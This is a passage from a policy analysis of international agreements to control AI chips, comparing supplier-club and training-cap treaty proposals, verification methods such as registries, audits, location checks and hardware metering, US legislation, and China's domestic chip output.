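Belfield concedes that the agreement would have drawbacks, of which evasion worries him least. Controls encourage smuggling, efforts to train good models with less computing power, and independent supply chains, but he notes that existing export controls already do this and that most assessments found little diversion. The finding of little diversion is out of date, given Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power.

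He also expects complaints about unfairness. The NPT divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not, and a chip agreement would create a similar hierarchy. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to pass a foreign review, especially if the suppliers did not meet the standard themselves. When Belfield wrote, a presidential order required American companies to report their largest training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Unless Congress enacted a similar requirement, the United States would be asking other countries to adopt rules that it no longer had.

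The remaining drawback is tension with China. Belfield answers that existing controls cut China off from advanced chips completely, while his agreement would offer it a way to regain access. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because since January 2026 the United States has been willing to license the H200 for China without requiring AI safety rules in return. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because of fears of espionage. If China could not join the body that decides who complies, it would have little practical chance of regaining access. The agreement would then deny chips to a rival but limit dangerous AI only in member countries.

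### A treaty that caps AI training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty with the other aim, which is to stop the development of AI that surpasses people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set it out article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that AI this capable could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. The treaty would control chips to enforce a halt that could last decades.

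The draft gives the United States and China control because a halt would fail if either leading power ignored it. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. The Council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, which is much faster than the Montreal Protocol allows. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

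The draft measures training runs in FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Developers already exceed the main cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figures, twenty times the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous. They call their figures best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

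Developers in other countries would need approval from both the United States and China. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would have to show its code and data to the technical body's staff and use only methods on an approved list. Either the American or the Chinese inspector could refuse permission.

To enforce the cap, members would have to know where the chips are. The draft requires them to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two standard servers. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same task or are linked by a fast connection. In the units of the American rules, the limit is a TPP of 253,440, and the American remote-access rule starts at about 47 times that.

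Scher and colleagues derive the number 16 from the training limits:

1. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Training rarely uses more than half of that, so 16 chips achieve about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.
2. At that speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes 7.3 days. An undeclared cluster could therefore reach the lower limit within about a week.
3. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. Someone could in theory break the ban with undeclared chips, but by then the result would probably be out of date.

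Governments would have 120 days to locate all larger clusters, place them in declared and monitored sites, and submit a register of the chips' type, number and location. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do.

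The trade rules would apply to more than AI chips. The technical body would track every new chip from the factory to a declared cluster, and production would stop wherever the body could not track the chips. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year, to prevent members from stockpiling them to prepare for breaking the treaty.

| Goods | Between members | To non-members |
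|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only with the consent of the whole Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other chips of the 28-nanometre generation or finer, and equipment for them | Free | Only with the technical body's authorisation |

The treaty would set stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips, because a country could join, build up a chip industry, then leave and supply itself for many years. The Missile Technology Control Regime likewise restricts production facilities more tightly than missiles.

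These provisions would reverse much of the present system. China's purchases of AI chips from other members would have a presumption of approval. The Netherlands would need Chinese as well as American consent before ASML could sell a lithography machine to South Korea or the United States. The last row would also affect ordinary trade. The 28-nanometre generation dates from around 2011, so a country outside the treaty would need authorisation to import almost any phone, laptop or modern car containing such chips, unless the negotiators exempted finished products. Belfield's agreement is far narrower, covering about one chip in 400,000.

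Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the draft allows for ending that too. If sanctions failed to stop a country from building a forbidden system, any member could sabotage or bomb that country's data centres as a last resort, whether or not it belonged to the treaty. To leave the treaty, a member would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. Before leaving, it would also have to surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government determined to build a forbidden system is unlikely to comply voluntarily, so the exit rule depends on the threat of force.

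Scher and colleagues accept that the draft would give up the American lead in AI and that the political will for it does not exist. They also propose smaller steps that governments could take first.

### Other versions of the cap

Treaties with the same limits can distribute power quite differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same training limits and the same limit of 16 H100s. But its council would have 15 seats, including one for each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide most questions by majority.

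The difference matters most for inspections of suspected secret sites. A majority of the 15-member council could order one anywhere. With the two-member council, the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory, so each would have to rely on its intelligence services and on routine monitoring of declared sites. The drawback of the larger council is that countries with few AI chips could outvote the two that have the most.

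Both versions would also restrict research, because better methods would weaken a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that pace, a training run at the 10²⁴ cap would match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, more than GPT-4 required. The version on the book's website would therefore restrict work on better training methods and on faster or more efficient AI chips. No existing export control agreement regulates what members' own engineers may design.

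Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler treaty in 2023. Its main provision was a global compute cap, which would ban the development of AI systems using more than an agreed amount of computing. It left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Such a treaty would be easier to draft, but each government would check its own companies until those negotiations succeeded.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how governments could enforce a cap, which it calls a "pause button". It combines limits built into the chips, records of where chips go and who uses them, and legal controls on production and export. It does not settle on one threshold but mentions figures common in proposals, such as 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster of that speed would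 contain about 100,000 H100s, compared with MIRI's limit of 16. A government could easily find an installation that large, but a developer could train a very large model with fewer chips.

The proposal's most useful addition is a way to revise the cap. Experts would test new models on a broad set of tasks and lower the cap accordingly whenever a model matched earlier ones with less computing. This would require fewer political decisions, although members would still argue about which tests to use. The tests also cannot reveal every danger.

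### How far are chips like uranium?

All these drafts borrow from nuclear agreements, and Belfield calls the analogy between training AI and enriching uranium "highly suggestive". Both processes depend on equipment that is hard to make. Natural uranium is of little use for bombs until a plant raises its share of uranium-235, a rare form of the element. Few countries can build such a plant, and even fewer can make leading AI chips.

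Large AI projects are also hard to hide. If growth continued as Belfield described, the biggest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find sites with 100,000 H100s and could probably find sites with 10,000, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. A cluster at their limit of 16 H100s draws only about 20 kilowatts, less than many electric car chargers. The comparison to a uranium plant therefore holds for the sites that matter most today, but much less for the small ones that MIRI's draft would also cover.

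The comparison is weaker for use. Power stations mostly run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bombs usually need about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference. No comparable difference separates permitted AI chips from forbidden ones, because the same H200 can run a chatbot for customers in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon. A treaty to limit dangerous AI must therefore include checks on how chips are used, while one meant only to deny them to a rival can concentrate on who has them.

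The amount of computing that matters also changes over time, whereas a simple bomb needs roughly the same amount of uranium now as it did in 1945. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take 10²² in a little over four years. MIRI's limits would then let anyone train it without approval. Belfield accepts that his own proposals would make much less sense if developers found far more efficient methods, or learned to train large models across many scattered sites.

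Chips become outdated quickly, unlike uranium-235, which keeps for hundreds of millions of years. This helps suppliers who want to deny a rival the best technology. The nearest nuclear equivalent is reactor fuel, which a power station uses up and has to replace. But an old chip can still do everything it did when it was new, so an existing stock does not become safe as it ages. MIRI's approach would also weaken suppliers' leverage. If members stopped designing better chips, a country outside the treaty would no longer fall behind by keeping its old ones, and would need replacements only as they wore out.

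The greatest difference is that every new bomb needs more uranium, while anyone who has a trained model can copy the file at almost no cost. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B for anyone to download in 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times MIRI's cap, and it runs on a single H100. An export ban on that chip would do little to stop people from using the model. MIRI's draft therefore tries to prevent such training and, for models already in circulation, limits only further training.

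India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea built them after leaving it, yet most observers still credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. An AI chip treaty with a similar record could still serve suppliers trying to stay ahead of a rival, but it would not be enough for Scher and colleagues, because a single country that built the system they fear would defeat the whole agreement.

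## Could anyone check that a chip agreement is being kept?

Governments could already check where most declared AI chips are if inspectors were allowed into the data centres. They could also use the records of companies that rent out the chips to check who uses them, though less reliably. Nobody has yet shown that an inspector could tell what the chips are computing if a government wanted to hide it. A supplier club could manage with the first two checks, but a treaty to limit AI training would also need the third.

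### Where, by whom and for what

| Question | Agreement to deny chips to a rival | Treaty to limit AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Needed for exported chips | Needed for all chips, including those that members make and use at home |
| Who uses them? | Needed wherever the rival could rent chips | Needed to know which developer is responsible |
| What are they computing? | Hardly needed | Needed, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work |

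A voluntary club could copy the missile regime and have no inspections, but then its members would not know whether a licensed chip had stayed with its buyer.

The likely cheaters also differ. Members of a supplier club mostly check foreign buyers, and the most serious cheater they usually face is a front company. Under a training treaty, governments check each other, and a government can order its companies to help it cheat. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 technical methods, therefore treats companies and states as separate kinds of opponent. Ansari recommends that tampering must leave traces, even if it remains possible, which is the standard nuclear inspectors apply to their own equipment.

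### Registries and random audits

An auditor can test a chip registry, such as the one Belfield proposes, by picking entries at random and asking to see those chips. Suppose the registry lists 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of them are missing. If the auditor checks 300, the chance that all of them are in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the audit has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The result would be almost the same for a registry of a million chips. If 0.1 per cent were missing, the same audit would have a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and the auditor would need to check about 3,000 chips to raise that to 95 per cent.

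The calculation assumes that the auditor chooses which chips to check, picks them one by one, and gives the owner no time to borrow substitutes. Imagine 100 data centres of equal size, one of which has sold all its chips. An auditor who counts every chip at three random sites has a 3 per cent chance of finding the empty one. Picking 300 individual chips from across all the sites brings the chance back to 95 per cent, but the auditor would have to visit about 95 sites. An audit that checks few chips can thus require a lot of travel, which is one reason for the interest in checking locations remotely.

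An auditor's failure to find a chip does not prove it was smuggled, since it may have broken and been scrapped. The registry must therefore record repairs and disposals too. Otherwise, anyone who stole or smuggled a chip could claim it had broken.

This kind of audit can't find a chip that was never registered, because the auditor selects chips to check only from the registry. A company could keep every registered chip in place while running thousands of unregistered ones elsewhere. Chips already smuggled into China would appear in a registry only if their owners declared them.

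*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes declarations and inspections for existing chips and factory monitoring for new ones. It favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because there are few factories and a developer could spread its work over many small sites.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for monitoring factories. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. At a chip factory, inspectors could compare the silicon discs that go in with the chips that come out. A standard disc has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, and some are always defective, so inspectors would have to count the rejects as well. They would still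 miss any chips made at factories they don't know about.

People inside a company may know about unregistered chips. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on it. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblowers and interviews to work well, though an employee who informs on a government takes a much greater risk than one who informs on a reseller.

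### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server at a known place can check a chip's location remotely by sending the chip a random number and timing the reply. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature identifies the chip.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server receives the chip's reply within 20 milliseconds of sending a message, the signal spent at most 10 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 2,000 kilometres of the server. The greatest possible distance in kilometres is about 100 times the delay in milliseconds.

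Busy networks and indirect cables only add to the delay, so a fast reply can prove that a chip is near the server. A chip that replies slowly might be in China, or in Thailand on a poor connection. The server must also be in the right place. Bangkok is only about 800 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to receive the reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

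The method assumes that the server is where its operator claims, that the signal travels through fibre, and that the key has never left the chip. The second assumption matters because radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, which would extend the 2,000 kilometres to 3,000. Scher and Thiergart consider the third the main weakness, since anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. MIRI's *Summary* of their review, published in March 2026, adds that the designers of current chips did not try to protect the key from a well-resourced attacker. The check is therefore more useful against resellers than against states.

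Engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence estimates location from network delays and data the chips report about themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary tool for managing data centres. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it and Nvidia could not use it to switch off a chip.

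On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also planned physical inspections after delivery, and that the software then covered more than 100,000 chips. One very large data centre may hold about that many. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit. The software can confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not for the older H100 and H200, which appear in several of the smuggling cases.

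Unlike a voluntary system, a compulsory one gives investigators a reason to look for a chip that stops reporting, because every lawful owner has to report. This advantage remains even if smugglers never install the software.

It also matters who does the checking. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, diverted any of it, which the company denies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended Megaspeed in November, saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips. He may be right, but another government would be unlikely to accept Nvidia's count as proof, because Nvidia profits from the sales.

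### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory for AI chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out its terms in June, when he offered it as an addition to the House version of the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to report on possible methods, 270 days to propose rules and one year to put them into force. It could choose among four kinds of "chip security mechanism" and vary them by region or company:

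- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements by an American company, or another that the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by signal delay
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could also keep a national registry of exported chips, recording each one's location and current user. It would review the methods every year for several years and could later demand stronger ones. It could waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice if, among other conditions, they overburdened American companies while too many foreign chips escaped similar rules.

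The Act does not direct the department to require hardware changes or any feature that could disable a chip. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, had described a stricter plan to Reuters, with rules that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Act does not apply to chips inside the United States, so it would support an agreement to deny chips to a rival but could not enforce a common limit on training.

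A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December it completed the same step as the MATCH Act towards inclusion in the final defence bill. Eastland reports that negotiators had made few changes to the bills, but Congress had not yet released or passed the final text. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, the requirement would take effect around the end of 2027.

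The chip industry's association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives told him in private the company could implement them. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, points out that the industry demanded worldwide testing before deployment, which is impossible. Nvidia's announcement in November largely settled whether tracking is possible, but it is still unclear how well tracking would withstand tampering.

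In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, so an owner who knows the date could prepare. The 95 per cent in the audit example would then mean little. However, the bill's wording does not rule out surprise visits, and the Commerce Department could require them in its regulations.

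### Who is using a rented chip?

Renting a chip moves no goods, so customs officers have nothing to stop, and a location check would find the chip where it should be. The nearest substitute for a border check is the data centre's knowledge of its customers. According to Ansari, a provider would need to establish the customer's identity, its real owners, its key staff and the purpose of the work. Providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. They could add up these chip-hours and raise a warning as a customer approached a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

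The American remote-access rule of November 2026 makes chip sellers partly responsible for these checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. They must also warn the buyer that a later change of use may need American permission. Sellers cannot avoid responsibility by not asking questions, because the rule treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for companies from the restricted countries, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by hiring an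 intermediary.

Each provider sees only its own customers, so a customer could stay below a limit by spreading its work over unrelated providers. A shared register of large customers would help, but only the governments that host the data centres could make all providers contribute to it. An international agreement could require those governments to do so. It would also need to define remote access, which the American rule does not do, as WilmerHale observes.

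Host governments can collect other useful figures. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a site draws enough power for 10,000 chips but its customer list accounts for only 6,000, officials can ask about the difference.

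The American threshold of 12 million TPP would be far too high for the strictest treaty drafts. It corresponds to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A customer computing at half that speed would reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty in about 15 days.

### What is the chip computing?

Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centre operators log every computing job. Inspectors would repeat a random sample of the jobs on other computers and compare the results. Each operator would then have to show that the computing hours it cannot explain are too few for a forbidden training run.

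The share of chip-hours that an operator must account for depends on the cap. At half its top speed on 8-bit numbers, one H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days, and its operator would have to account for 96 per cent of them to rule out a hidden run of that size. But a developer could spread the run over a whole year, and the operator would then have to account for 99.7 per cent. With a cap ten times higher, about 97 per cent would be enough for the year. Under a low cap, even an operator that is keeping the agreement would therefore have to account for almost all of its chip-hours.

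The inspectors also need a computer on which to repeat the jobs. Both sides would have to trust that it won't leak code or models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors could instead look for signs of training from outside, such as heavy power use and constant traffic between chips. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from such signs with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten types of model. At that rate, it would mislabel about 500 in every 10,000 computing jobs. The result also comes from operators who were not trying to deceive anyone, and no researcher has systematically tested how well this works when operators do try. Power use alone is weaker evidence, because a climate simulation can look much like a training run.

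A more promising idea is to limit the connections between groups of chips, which inspectors would check by looking at the cables rather than the code. During training, chips must repeatedly exchange corrections to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, while a page of text from the finished model is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. Such a group can answer customers' questions but cannot usefully join a large training run elsewhere.

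This too depends on the cap, since 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about three months. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication, which would weaken any fixed limit on the connections.

### Hardware that measures or limits use

Engineers could build the check into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a design in which a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case. This processor could count the AI chip's operations, save samples of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. If someone opened the case, the device would disable itself.

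Another design that Ansari reviews spreads thousands of tiny blocks across the chip. Each block lets the chip work only until an allowance runs out, and the owner then needs a new licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a per cent of an H100. The cheapest approach would use the counters that the H100 already has for its operations and data traffic. But Nvidia built those for finding faults, and Ansari rates them the weakest option against a determined cheat.

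Governments would also have to trust the monitoring hardware. China and the United States would each suspect a hidden weakness in the other's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest either a joint design with every choice open to review, or two processors in each device, one from each side, that lock the chip if their results differ. They guess that doubling the security parts might raise those parts' share of the cost from 5 to 10 per cent. The sealed case is harder to verify than the processor, because engineers can check a circuit design mathematically but have no comparable way to prove that a case will resist attack.

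Production would need supervision too, with cameras, inspectors from each side and detailed tests of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a cheat had altered 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a single altered device, the chance is one in a thousand. Testing at this rate may be enough to deter a secret training programme, which needs many chips, but not to protect a finished model, which Aarne and Petrie warn might be copied using just one compromised device.

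### How ready are the methods?

Ansari grades methods on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new research), requiring research and development, and speculative. The other reviews give less formal estimates. The table's assessments of audits and connection limits come from Scher and Thiergart, its assessments of location checks come partly from MIRI, and its assessments of factory monitoring come from Aarne and Petrie. The rest are Ansari's.

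| Method | Question it helps answer | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and cameras in data centres | Where | Almost immediately, if inspectors have access |
| Location checks by signal delay | Where | In commercial use; not secure against states |
| Monitoring of factories | Where | A basic version fairly soon; high assurance takes longer |
| Cloud billing records | Who | Deployable now |
| Customer identity checks | Who | Near-term; coordination between providers is the obstacle |
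| Recognising training from outside signs | What for | Deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against cheats |
| Limits on connections between chips | What for | Small changes to existing technology |
| Metering inside the chip | What for | Requires research and development |

The methods that are ready mostly require people to enter buildings or read company records, while less intrusive ones are still in development. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that more access can often make up for missing technology. They think governments could verify many agreements even at short notice, but only with strong political support.

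Estimates of how long the hardware would take vary. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the second processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years until enough chips have them. On that estimate, a programme that started at the end of 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034. Ansari fears that by then chip production may no longer be concentrated in so few companies.

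### An inspectorate for AI

In June 2026 three arms control researchers, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposed an international body to do the checking. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, draws on a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that describes 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties' own officials carry out the inspections 95 per cent of the time. In treaties among many states, an international organisation does so 47 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as in two-state treaties. Such organisations also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

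Their new body would take its institutional form, especially its dealings with industry, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has about 100 inspectors. Its technical model would be the nuclear test ban organisation, which listens for explosions through a network of 337 facilities. It would work in three layers:

1. A global network would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, along with reports that companies volunteer.
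2. Inspectors would visit the largest data centres routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a member asked.
3. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, without any government having to accuse another.

The third layer, an automatic trigger for inspections, is the most original. Under existing treaties, governments tend not to request a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. With an automatic trigger, no government has to make the request. But the trigger depends on a low rate of false alarms, and Ansari found no published study that measures this rate for power data. If it sent inspectors to every weather centre with a new supercomputer, members would soon ask for a veto over inspections.

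The treaty statistics are also weaker support than they seem. They record what negotiators chose, not whether it worked, and even in agreements among many states, fewer than half of the verification mechanisms use an international inspectorate. For a deal between the United States and China alone, the same figures point towards mutual inspection. The test ban network is an encouraging precedent, because it has operated for years although the treaty has never entered into force. Governments could likewise start sharing data on chips before agreeing on inspections.

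Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with weapons fails in some respects. Inspectors of chemical plants look for a substance, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The rules would also need constant revision, since AI changes every 6 to 24 months. Staffing may be the most practical problem, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

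### Trade secrets and military data

Companies and armed forces have good reasons to keep inspectors out, but some checks reveal much less than others. A count of chips shows how much computing power a company has, which competitors can often estimate anyway. A signal-delay check may reveal only a chip's general location. Job logs are far more sensitive, because they can expose training methods, customers' data and the model itself.

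Most proposals try to let an inspector learn whether a statement is true and nothing else. Some AI chips already have a protected mode that could run a program both sides had approved in advance, without showing either side the other's data. Inspectors could use it to test a model without obtaining a copy. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not keep these secrets from a capable state. The protection might therefore satisfy a company worried about competitors sooner than it would a government worried about foreign spies. Limits on connections avoid much of this problem because inspectors need no access to code, though they would still have to enter the building.

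Military data centres are harder to check, because even their location and size may be secret. Members could exempt them up to an agreed number of chips, which inspectors would count at the factory but not check afterwards. That might suit a treaty with a high cap on training compute. But under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, an exempt site with 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in little more than a day. An agreement that only denies chips to a rival would not need inspectors at its members' own military sites.

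## Would controls still matter if China makes its own chips?

China already makes AI chips, though far fewer than its companies want. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, by Epoch AI's median estimate, against about 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Chinese companies would need far more than that to keep up with American ones, but it is more than enough to train models that a strict treaty would forbid.

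### What China can make in 2026

Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950DT, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of about 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 series on 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to grow to about 17 times next year.

The gap in practice is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei compensates by linking more chips. One of its systems joins 384, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. These systems are Huawei's strongest products, but each one uses many scarce chips.

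Lithography limits how good China's chips can be. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch expects that ratio to last until 2030. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank silicon wafer into a finished Ascend processor, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

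Memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Epoch worked out the 2026 total by asking what memory was available for each model:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms make in bulk |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

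On these figures, chips with foreign memory provide about two-fifths of the computing power Huawei will produce this year. TSMC also reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, which Huawei obtained through another customer without TSMC's knowledge. So China does not yet make all of its own chips entirely by itself. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

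Even the Chinese share of the memory is in doubt. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, planned to start limited production of an advanced type in late 2026, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its output was usable. The figure at SK Hynix is around 70 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips may therefore be too high, but losing them all would reduce Huawei's computing output by only about 14 per cent.

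Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production have differed widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips from all of China, while people familiar with Huawei's plans gave figures of 300,000 to 400,000. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations collected these figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), which also tests a deliberately high figure of 800,000. Epoch now estimates that Huawei made that many. For 2026, McGuire used 1 million as his middle case and 2 million as his high case. An earlier Bloomberg report, carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, described a plan to make 600,000, but that figure covers only the 910C.

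The public forecasts were thus too low, perhaps by half or more. The comparison with Nvidia has held up better. McGuire's high case put Huawei at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, much the same as Epoch's result. The two studies are not fully independent, since both rely on Huawei's published plans and on the research firm SemiAnalysis. They leave out Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese AI computing production, which would put the whole country at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's output.

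### Why are 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong?

Few H200s had reached China by July 2026, even though Washington had allowed their sale, which is surprising if Chinese companies are so short of chips. American officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. But *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

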